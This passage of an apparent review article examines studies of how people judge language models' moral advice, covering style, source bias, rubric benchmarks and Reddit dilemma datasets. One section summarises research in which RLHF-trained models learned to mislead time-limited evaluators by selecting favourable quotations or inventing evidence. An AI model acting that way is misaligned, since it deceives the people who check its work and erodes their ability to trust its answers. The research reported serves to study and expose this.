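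Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a short justification. Two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, answered each scenario thirty times. The researchers then recruited 230 new participants in three groups, and each participant read about 45 answers, some human and some AI. The AI answers were davinci-002's for one group, davinci-003's for another, and a rewritten version of davinci-002's for the third. Participants guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The agreement score is 1 for agreement with both, 0.5 for agreement with one and 0 for neither.

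The models' answers were longer than the human ones and had far fewer typos, but these advantages do not seem to have been enough on their own to win people over. Participants agreed more with the humans in the scenarios without moral stakes (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more with the models in the personal dilemmas (by 0.49). Agreement did not differ significantly in the impersonal dilemmas.

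When guessing who had written an answer, participants tended to attribute short answers, answers with typos and answers in the first person to humans. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the davinci-002 group and 71% in the davinci-003 group. But none of the three features predicted whether they agreed with an answer in either group. The only one that predicted agreement anywhere in the experiment was the use of the first person, in the rewritten set.

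This is the best evidence against the strong version of the style argument, but it covers only three crude features. It leaves out warmth, confidence, balance and vocabulary, which people usually have in mind when they say a model writes well. Garcia and colleagues did look at individual words, and found that "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement and "murder" predicted agreement. But those words are as much a part of the reasons as of the style. They are also tied to particular scenarios, since a word like "deaths" appears mostly in the dilemmas where people approve least of the proposed action.

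Length and agreement might also have seemed unrelated because two effects cancelled out. Participants more often took long answers for a machine's, and they agreed less with answers they took for a machine's. This should have lowered agreement with long answers a little, unless length also raised agreement in some other way, such as by making an answer look thorough. Alternatively, the first effect could have been too small to notice. For example, if participants took long answers for human 20 percentage points less often, and agreed 10 points more often with answers they took for human, length would lower agreement by only 2 points in this way.

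### What belief about the source explains

In all three kinds of scenario, participants agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. On this account, surface features affect agreement only indirectly, by influencing who readers think wrote the text.

The experiment can't show that the belief came first, though, because participants weren't assigned beliefs about the source but formed their own on the same screen where they said whether they agreed. Someone could have decided that a machine wrote a justification because they found it cold or wrongheaded. Garcia and colleagues themselves report a similar pattern, in which participants took cost-benefit vocabulary as a sign of AI even though the models were no more utilitarian than the people. Experiments that control what readers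 are told about the source, such as the main one by Meincke and colleagues, give better evidence that a belief about the source changes the rating.

The bias also varied between models. In personal dilemmas it was large in the davinci-002 group (0.84 standard deviations) and close to absent in the davinci-003 group (0.11). The Bayes factor for davinci-003 was 0.16, which means the data were about six times as likely if there was no bias as if there was one. Garcia and colleagues expect the belief effect to carry over to newer models because it depends on attitudes to machines in general, but they add that this needs testing. The difference between these two closely related models is a strong reason to test it.

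### What the rewriting showed

To make davinci-002's justifications look human, Garcia and colleagues had davinci-003 condense each one into one or two sentences of under 120 characters. They told it to keep the meaning, avoid abstract concepts and make an occasional spelling mistake, and gave it three human justifications to imitate. The model made so many mistakes that the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. The rewritten answers matched the human ones in length and typos.

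Participants found these answers harder to identify, but they still did better than chance. In personal dilemmas, people had agreed more with the models than with the humans, but now they agreed with both about equally. Garcia and colleagues infer that how well a moral judgment is written probably affects whether people accept it. That would support the style argument, since the verdicts, and supposedly the reasons, had not changed.

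The first of two problems with this inference is that the researchers rewrote davinci-002's answers, but the preference for the model in personal dilemmas was statistically significant only for davinci-003. The preference for davinci-002's original answers was 0.31 standard deviations, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.72. After rewriting, it was 0.10, with a Bayes factor of 0.19, which favours no difference. The researchers' significant test compared all three groups at once, so its result may mostly reflect the gap between davinci-003's original answers and the other two groups. Rewriting davinci-003's answers would have been the cleaner test.

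The second problem is that cutting a justification to 120 characters removes some of its reasons. One of davinci-003's original answers, about whether to leave an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather upholstery, weighs human life against possessions, appeals to moral responsibility and concedes that the mess would be inconvenient. A one-sentence summary might keep only the first point. If people then like the answer less, they may be reacting to the missing reasons rather than the writing.

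Raters may have preferred davinci-003 in personal dilemmas because it gave the popular answer every time while the thirty humans disagreed among themselves, rather than because of its writing or judgment. It refused to sacrifice one person for others more consistently than the human participants did, and most people share that reluctance. This explanation resembles Appiah's account of GPT-4's success, that it had found a cultural average. The published scores can't confirm it, because they average agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification.

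The experiment found no detectable effect of length or typos alone on how much people agree with a moral justification, but people agreed less with texts they thought a machine had written. It is still unclear whether better prose raises agreement when the verdict and the reasons stay the same. The models were already old when the researchers collected the data, between February and May 2024, and Garcia and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot of one generation of models.

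### What matching the style can fix

The researchers who compared GPT-4 with columnists tried to control for these problems. Even when the replies matched in length, readers rated the model's at least as highly as the columnists'. This rules out the simplest form of the style argument, that people just give higher ratings to longer text.

Replies of the same length can still differ in warmth, in how confidently they state a verdict, and in how many readers they risk annoying. Appiah warned the man with the trust fund, while GPT-4 reassured him. Adjustments for length or layout don't account for this difference, and it isn't clear that they should, because choosing whether to warn or reassure is part of the judgment.

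Showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing removes the differences that would identify its advice as machine-written, but it also gives GPT-4 the manner of a professional who has spent years learning to write to strangers about their problems. If readers trust advice that sounds like The Ethicist, they now give some of that trust to the imitation. The matched design is good for testing whether readers can tell the two apart, but less good for testing judgment, since it may raise the model's W while removing the distraction of a different style.

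A better design would cross the two factors. For each letter, the researchers would first list the verdict and the reasons in Appiah's reply and in GPT-4's. Then they would have each list written up twice, once in each style, which gives four replies:

| | Appiah's style | GPT-4's style |
|---|---|---|
| **Appiah's verdict and reasons** | his original reply, or close to it | his reasons, rewritten |
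| **GPT-4's verdict and reasons** | its reasons, rewritten | its original reply, or close to it |

The average difference between the columns would estimate the effect of the writing, and the average difference between the rows would estimate the effect of the content. Garcia and colleagues carried out half of this design, because they rewrote the model's reasons in human style but did not rewrite the human reasons in the model's style. None of the studies that used The Ethicist's letters crossed the two factors. The results would still depend on how faithfully the rewriting kept the reasons, so someone would have to check each version against the list. They would also show only which content readers prefer, which can be the wrong content.

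### Warm and competent advisers

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao that varied a chatbot's tone. The 447 participants came from a Chinese survey platform, and most were young, urban and well educated. Each talked with a chatbot about stress and how to cope with it, for about six minutes and twenty turns. Some had a warm chatbot that expressed care and used emojis, while others had a formal, efficient and logical one, which the researchers called competent.

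Participants then read a moral dilemma in which people might either be harmed or die, and the chatbot gave a scripted recommendation either to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or to refuse to cause any harm. Participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, how capable it was of moral emotions such as concern, and how much it seemed to be a moral agent, meaning one that makes deliberate choices and can be held responsible for them.

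The warm chatbot did not consistently get better ratings, as it should have if ratings simply rewarded a pleasant manner. Zhang told PsyPost that, to the researchers' surprise, conversational style on its own had little effect on how people saw the chatbot's moral agency or emotions. Their views depended on how well the tone fit the situation. People tended to trust the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but when lives were at stake they attributed more agency and emotion to the competent one, especially if it recommended sacrificing one person to save several.

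This counts against the simple claim that a nicer tone earns a higher score, but not against the broader argument about style. The chatbot's scripted recommendations were the same in both tones, yet tone still changed the ratings once the stakes were taken into account. If participants had been rating only the judgment, matching the tone to the occasion shouldn't have helped. But they were rating the chatbot, and people may reasonably care whether an adviser grasps how serious a situation is. Because the responses were scripted, the results concern how people react to tone, not what any particular model can do.

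Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, who read short descriptions of moral dilemmas that young adults might face and imagined getting advice from a conversational agent based on a language model. People who found such agents more likeable and more intelligent also rated them as more moral, meaning better able to tell right from wrong. This link did not depend on how much autonomy and intention they attributed to the agents. Liew and colleagues suggest that users may infer moral ability from social appeal and cognitive competence, and they recommend that designers add signs of uncertainty, references to sources and prompts to consult a qualified person.

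The survey is weak evidence about advice, however. Participants imagined the conversation, so they had no actual text to judge. They also answered every question in one sitting, and someone who is enthusiastic about chatbots will tend to rate them as likeable, intelligent and moral all at once. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments with live chatbots. The survey does show that people associate likeability with morality in a machine, but one would expect this whether or not a pleasant style can raise moral ratings.

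### Tasks with a checkable answer

Moral dilemmas rarely have an agreed answer, so it's hard to prove that raters have rewarded good writing despite bad judgment. Business and programming problems sometimes have answers that researchers can check. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. In one task, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands it should invest in, using a spreadsheet that looked comprehensive and notes from interviews with people in the company. The researchers put details in the interview notes that changed the answer, and designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably miss them but a careful consultant could find them.

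Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Yet graders gave their written recommendations higher scores for quality, even when the recommendations were incorrect. The better writing must therefore have raised the scores by more than the worse judgment lowered them.

That result is the clearest evidence that ratings can reward the writing more than the judgment, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 would fail it, and on tasks that suited GPT-4, its users' work improved in substance as well as presentation. The consultants also wrote the recommendations with GPT-4's help, so the graders weren't rating a model's unedited advice. A current model might well get the case right. But the finding is as much about the graders as the model, and a newer model that fails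 on a harder case could present its mistake even more attractively.

Training may widen the gap between approval and correctness. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. Ideally, people approve of correct answers and the model learns to be correct, but it can also learn to look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with small open models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, then checked their decisions against the known answers.

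After the training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers by picking out favourable quotations or inventing evidence. Nobody had intended this, but the training shifted the models' outputs towards whatever the evaluators accepted, and evaluators with a few minutes per answer accepted many wrong ones.

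Terwiesch and Meincke suspected that human feedback had made GPT-4 agreeable, which is a milder version of the same idea. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that approval and correctness can diverge during ordinary training, without anyone trying to deceive. It doesn't confirm the suspicion about GPT-4, since their models were much smaller and large developers use more than one kind of feedback. The parallel with moral advice is worrying because raters of an advice column also read quickly and, unlike the evaluators in the experiment, have no known answer that could expose their mistakes afterwards.

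### Persuasion as a rival explanation

Besides good judgment and good prose, unusual persuasiveness could earn a model a high score. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Persuasion and style overlap, but a text can be pleasant to read without changing anyone's mind, and a persuasive one may work by choosing arguments that suit the reader. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, argued in 2024 that language models were already as persuasive as humans but that little was known about how. If they persuade mainly through their choice of arguments, matching length, tone and vocabulary would leave most of their advantage in place, and researchers who controlled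 carefully for style could still mistake persuasiveness for good judgment.

The results on persuasion don't transfer directly to advice columns, because a canvasser wants a donation, whereas GPT-4 was writing a single reply to a stranger's letter and its readers were rating advice meant for someone else. Still, Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade him that its ethical advice is good, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that models have become "really capable of finding our sweet spots." He has stopped reading The Ethicist since he ran the experiment, because he feels he might as well ask ChatGPT. If he is right about persuasion, the experiment may not have justified that decision.

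Researchers could test this by having one model defend opposite verdicts on the same letter. It could tell the man with the trust fund to confess in one reply and to keep quiet in the other, in the same style and with the best arguments it can find. If separate groups of readers gave both replies the same high score, the score would measure how well the model argues, since at least one reply gives him bad advice.

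## The view that moral competence has to be tested directly

A model that can argue equally well that a man who writes for advice should confess and that he should keep quiet has shown that it can argue, but it may not know which facts in his letter matter, or its advice may not depend on them. Some researchers think neither readers' scores nor agreement with popular verdicts can settle this, so they want to test the model's reasoning directly.

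### Right answers and right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that moral competence has to be tested directly. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the argument to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where he teaches. *Moral performance* means giving morally appropriate answers, while *moral competence* means giving them based on the considerations that make them appropriate.

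Suppose two advisers both tell the man with the trust fund to confess, one because his spouse has been making decisions without knowing about the fund, the other because advice columns nearly always recommend honesty. If the man had instead hidden some money for only a week to pay for a surprise anniversary trip, the first adviser would let him wait, but the second would still tell him to confess. Their advice on the original letter was equally good, and a reader who saw only those two replies might have preferred the second.

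May told the site that the rating studies had led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise, a term that "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for." He and his co-authors think moral competence would be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example if it were used to allocate organs for transplant.

According to the site, there are several obstacles to testing for moral competence. Models have in effect memorized the internet, including the standard moral test questions and commentary on them. Researchers therefore need new questions for which the answer a model would guess people want to hear is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models are also brittle, sometimes giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form, so researchers should repeat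 each scenario in different wordings and formats. Morality also depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine to keep a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Each test question should therefore have parts that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and some not, to see whether the answer changes only when it should.

This last proposal seems the most useful. Researchers can't easily look inside a model to find the reason for its answer, but if the answer changes with the relevant facts and not with the others, the model is at least behaving as if it had the right reasons. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant. Nobody will argue that the day of the week is, but people might well disagree about whether the family's wish for secrecy should count. Haas and colleagues admit that no clever test solves this problem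 of pluralism, and suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, but the roadmap only proposes tests and doesn't report results. Other scholars think the answer is already clear from how the models work. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, said that models predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt and that this isn't moral reasoning. He may be right, but someone who wants advice still can't tell from this whether the model will notice a fact that changes their case.

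### Dividing competence into parts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five tasks and tested each one. With the trust-fund letter, an adviser would have to

1. pick out the morally relevant features, such as the spouse's long hours and false beliefs about the money;
2. decide how much each feature matters, including the family's wish for secrecy;
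3. say why each one matters;
4. combine these reasons into an overall judgment;
5. notice what else they would need to know, such as whether the terms of the trust forbid disclosure.

The researchers gave these tasks to six models: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first experiment used twelve short cases from earlier research. Twenty-two laypeople also answered these cases, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each. Then 590 other people saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

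No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks. The exception was reaching a clear overall conclusion, where only Llama 3.3 outperformed the laypeople. The models' advantage was largest in identifying relevant features and asking for missing information. Only GPT-4o outperformed the laypeople at explaining why the features mattered.

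### When nobody has sorted the facts

Kilov and colleagues suspected that standard moral dilemmas were too easy because their writers had already selected the details that matter. A person who finds someone injured in the street has to pick out the relevant details, such as the injury, from irrelevant ones, such as the lighting.

The second experiment began with unpublished stories, which the models couldn't have memorized. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the stories to remove morally loaded language, so that the wording didn't signal which facts were relevant and which weren't. An independent moral philosopher then chose the best twelve. Twelve professional philosophers and a new group of laypeople responded to them, and the researchers again kept the best answers. The 586 judges were also new.

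The table shows how often judges would choose each system's answer over the laypeople's for identifying the relevant features. The shares are calculated from the published coefficients with the formula used in the earlier sections.

| System | Standard cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
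| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than laypeople at weighing the features. No system differed significantly from the laypeople at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini was better than the laypeople at noticing missing information.

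Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made dilemmas may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning because they skip the step that some models find hardest. This applies to the advice-column studies too. The man with the trust fund had already identified his secret as the problem and described it in a few paragraphs, so neither Appiah nor GPT-4 had to find it. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad week at home may not have identified the problem yet.

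The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it appears, though. The two experiments used different cases, judges and human respondents, so the models' relative decline might partly reflect better human answers the second time. Each experiment had only twelve cases, and the researchers didn't control for style.

The larger problem is that all the judges were members of the public, so the study still measures rated preference, although with more precise questions than "which is more useful?" The researchers were surprised that the philosophers didn't beat the laypeople. Training in ethics may not help people see what matters in a story about someone's family, or the judges may not have been able to tell when it had helped.

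Seth Lazar, a philosopher and one of the study's authors, has since become more optimistic about the models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls the experiment a "baby eval" and says that length and style often sway human raters. His group then generated 1,000 cases and added three kinds of distraction, including irrelevant detail and a surrounding chat transcript. They compared the features that each model picked out with and without the distractions. Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise," since the lists largely matched for all but one very small model.

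This bigger test should carry more weight on whether irrelevant detail distracts models, but it compares each model only with itself, so a model that overlooks the spouse's false beliefs in both versions of a story passes. Lazar allows that the test may not be sensitive enough, and that anyone who has condensed a situation to 500 words has already done most of the work of identifying what matters. His group has also begun to test models on 190 first-person video clips, where no written summary picks out the relevant details, but the group has no human baseline.

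### How a rubric produces a score

When answers are graded with a rubric, experts rather than readers decide what matters, and they do so before seeing any answer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at this for moral reasoning. For this benchmark, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In a little over half of the scenarios, a model advises a person, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In the rest, the model itself has to decide what to do.

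Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. They assess whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, weighs the considerations against one another, helps the person to act, and avoids harmful advice. The expert gives each criterion a weight from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 for things that a good answer should avoid. A second expert reviews the rubric, and a language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

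An answer gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. The simplest formula that behaves this way is

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

where negative weights count as positive numbers. Here is an invented example with five criteria, for two invented replies to the man with the trust fund. The warm one reads:

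*You kept this secret because you wanted to be loved for yourself, and there is no shame in that. But your spouse has been planning a career without the full picture. It may be a hard conversation, but honesty will bring you closer.*

And the blunt one:

*Tell your spouse, who has been working long hours without knowing where your money comes from. Expect to be asked what else you have lied about. If the first talk goes badly, see a counsellor together.*

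| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the spouse has made decisions about work without knowing the truth | +3 | met | met |
| Weighs the family's wish for secrecy against the spouse's claim to know | +3 | not met | not met |
| Warns that the spouse will wonder what else he has hidden | +2 | not met | met |
| Suggests a practical step beyond the conversation itself | +2 | not met | met |
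| Promises that the truth will strengthen the marriage | −2 | makes the promise | avoids it |

The total weight is 12. The warm reply earns 3 points and scores 25, while the blunt one earns 9 and scores 75. Many readers would probably prefer the warm reply, especially if they imagined being the man. It loses points for its last and most attractive sentence, because the writer can't know how the spouse will react.

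Oddly, this kind of scoring also gives points to a blank answer. In the example, it would earn 2 points for not making the promise, for a score of 17. In *MoReBench* itself, the negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so by this formula a model that wrote nothing would average about 10.

### What the benchmark found

Chiu and colleagues mainly scored *thinking traces*, the text a reasoning model produces before its final answer. Across fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These are averages of the published results for each model, and the figures in the article's text are a few points lower.) The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because a trace can satisfy a criterion about harm by not mentioning the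 harmful option.

When the models failed, it was often because they didn't connect one fact with another. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may think less independently and so play worse in upcoming tournaments, while GPT-5-mini identified this. The Claude models tended to analyse the considerations in a detached way and recommend a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. GPT-4's advice in the Wharton study had similar faults, although the raters there didn't much mind them.

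Larger models didn't reliably do better. The largest model didn't have the highest score in any of the five model families, and the smallest did in three of them. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models spell out more steps in longer traces, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When they corrected for average length by calculating the score per 1,000 characters, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

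The scores were also almost unrelated to the models' results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and to their ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.22. Users' votes would be expected to show little relation to the scores if people reward something other than careful reasoning. But with only fourteen models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to almost 0.7, so the data don't rule out a link between moral reasoning and either capability or popularity.

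Thinking traces are also an uncertain guide to a model's reasons. For the closed models, the researchers often had only a generated summary of the trace. Scores for traces and final answers correlated weakly before the correction for length (0.21) and moderately after it (0.47), and neither correlation was statistically significant. So a model might list the right considerations in its trace and then give advice that barely depends on them. The tests that Haas and colleagues propose would check for this dependence, whereas a rubric scores the reasons that a model writes down.

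### A benchmark for moral assistants

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) start from the question of what a person should get from a moral adviser. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, they argue that people's own moral abilities would wither if a machine simply gave them verdicts. In their view, an *artificial moral assistant* should instead set out the considerations and the reasoning so that the user can decide.

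The AMAeval benchmark breaks moral reasoning into two steps. The model first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks whether the consequences of an action satisfy that precept. In one case, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die, and the value of sanctity becomes the precept to uphold the sanctity of life. The second step is deduction, but the first is *abduction*, which means finding a rule that would explain what respecting sanctity means in this case, and more than one rule could do so.

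The researchers tested open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families, leaving out closed models and reasoning models. The models judged reasoning written by GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, then produced their own. All of them did worse overall at deriving precepts than at applying them. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters produced acceptable reasoning 90% of the time when applying a precept and 47% of the time when deriving one. The best overall score was about 62 out of 100, for a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher in this study, but in three of the four families the largest did worse than the next largest.

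This result fits Chiu and colleagues' finding that models are weak at weighing considerations, since both concern moral reasoning where no rule gives the answer. But the measurement is rough. A small model trained on human judgments graded the reasoning, and it agreed with the human labels in only 75% of test cases. It passed 98% of one model's deductions, but the true share of sound ones could be much lower. The human judges also disagreed among themselves, with agreement of about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

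### Whose criteria?

One objection is that moral experts disagree, so a rubric can only record what one or two of them think. The invented rubric above gives 3 points for weighing the family's wish for secrecy. A philosopher who thinks a family has no say in what a man tells his spouse would remove that criterion, and the blunt reply would then score 100. But Appiah might reasonably think that an adviser who ignores the family has left a quarter of the letter unaddressed.

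The main reply is that a rubric scores the considerations in an answer and doesn't require a particular verdict. Chiu and colleagues tested this by having two groups of experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. Lazar defends a similar standard, that an answer should be reasonable, meaning well argued and within a range that people in a pluralist society can accept. He doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers.

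The reply works for verdicts, but people also disagree about which considerations count and how much. Chiu and colleagues report good agreement between experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but those experts were deciding whether an answer met a given criterion. Their agreement doesn't show that two experts working separately would have written the same criteria. More than four-fifths of the 53 experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, a kind of narrowness that worries Haas and colleagues.

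Rubrics can also assume a moral theory. A second set of 150 scenarios in *MoReBench* makes the theory explicit by asking models to reason according to one of five theories. Models scored about 66 on Kant's duty-based ethics and 65 on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from rational agreement. Naming the theory is better than leaving it hidden in a rubric's weights, but the writers of the main rubrics didn't have to name one. AMAeval also states its assumptions. Its values come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgments, and the researchers say that other populations could substitute their own values.

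### Criteria that ask too much

Zhu and Lazar (2026), who also favor direct tests, argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the experts' criteria made the models look worse than they are. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, each criterion should describe what most good answers would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes, and they rewrote 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of thirteen models' final answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

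The invented rubric has the same fault. Its criterion "warns that the spouse will wonder what else he has hidden" is Appiah's own warning, and a good adviser might give a different one. If the criterion said only "warns that the conversation may go badly," the warm reply would probably pass because it mentions a hard conversation, and its score would rise from 25 to 42.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics, as the experts had, and measured how much of the experts' content the models' rubrics contained. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics contained 89% of it, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers to the same cases. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that models know the relevant considerations but don't put all of them into one answer, which nobody should expect of a good answer.

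This criticism of the benchmark is fair, but the new figures may overstate the models' competence. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86% of the experts' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84%. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar read such results as a sign that even small models have substantial moral knowledge. A simpler explanation for at least some of the results is that the criteria became so general that almost any sensible text meets them. Long lists of considerations are also likely to include most of what an expert would think of, but someone with a dilemma needs to know which ones matter in their case.

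It is also unclear what a good score would be. Zhu and Lazar point out that without human answers to the same task, nobody can say whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do. The nearest thing to a baseline is the experts' reasoning in the 30 test cases, which averaged 0.53 and 0.55. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, those averages are below the scores for the models' ordinary answers. But the formula that Chiu and colleagues print runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 is equivalent to about 77 out of 100, slightly above every model's score in Zhu and Lazar's comparison before the rewriting.

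### Models grading models

Because experts can't read every answer, a model usually does the grading, and it may favour text that resembles its own. Chiu and colleagues checked GPT-oss-120b against human experts on 7,176 decisions about answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false passes and false fails, was 76 out of 100 in the category where it did worst. GPT-5 scored 77 at about eighty times the cost. The grader's preferences also affect the result less when it answers a yes-or-no question about one criterion than when it picks the better of two answers.

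The problem is greater in Zhu and Lazar's study, because models rewrote the criteria, reviewed the rewriting and graded the answers. Their results show no sign that a model favours itself. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points from its own rewriting, close to the average gain of 18.4. GPT-oss-120b, grading its own answers, gave itself 84.5 after the rewriting, a lower score than twelve of the thirteen other models received.

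Such comparisons would not reveal a bias that all models share. If models tend to phrase moral considerations alike, criteria written in a model's wording will fit every model's answers and raise all their scores. All thirteen scores did rise, by 17 to 21 points, but more general criteria would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to score human-written answers against both versions of the rubric and see whether those scores rise as much.

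## Whether models weigh moral considerations as people do

Researchers can use a rubric to compare a model's answer with what experts think matters, or they can compare it with what ordinary people bring up when they discuss the same problem. The three views predict different results for the second comparison. If one well-argued answer covers the considerations that people would raise, its high ratings look deserved. It might instead express a narrower set so well that many readers wouldn't notice what was missing.

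### One post, four verdicts

Several research groups have used r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The official verdict comes from the comment with the highest score, counted as upvotes minus downvotes.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, put 10,826 of these posts to seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku, PaLM 2 Bison and small versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. In one post, a woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill. The shop kept the pills locked up, so the buyer had to ask an employee for one. The woman refused because she thought her sister should learn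 to talk to people.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the woman, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared her, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. The top Reddit commenter blamed the woman, on the grounds that a lesson in confidence is fine in a Starbucks queue but not when a pregnancy is at stake. In the explanations that Sachdeva and van Nuenen quote, only this commenter considers what might happen if the sister went without the pill. The models' explanations are about empathy, independence and how much one sister owes another.

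Across all the posts, each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models agreed little with one another. Their pooled verdicts came close to the Redditors' consensus, but the verdict someone gets from a single chatbot depends a good deal on which one they ask. The models are old, and three of them are small.

### Measuring the distance from a crowd

An official verdict doesn't show how divided the commenters were. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses their individual verdicts instead. The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o mini retell each one without the forum's jargon, partly to limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the person asking, and partly because models are trained on a lot of Reddit text. They then discarded every post that GPT-4o mini still identified as coming from the forum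 in any of three attempts. The remaining 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%), with 51,776 human judgments, make up the Moral Dilemma Dataset.

Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, about 32 times on average. The measure of agreement is the gap between two shares:

Δ = | share of people who find the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that do |

Δ is the gap between the share of commenters who approve and the share of a model's answers that approve, so 60% and 90% give a Δ of 0.30. The average was about 0.25 for the GPT models (GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for the Claude models. A "council" that pooled answers from all ten models had the smallest gap, at 0.22.

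It's hard to tell from these averages whether the models did well. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size by consensus, the share of commenters on the majority side, which runs from 0.5 to 1. An adviser that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, ranging from about 0.05 in the group with the most consensus to 0.45 in the group with the least. Tossing a coin for every answer would give about the same average, but with the largest gaps where people agree most.

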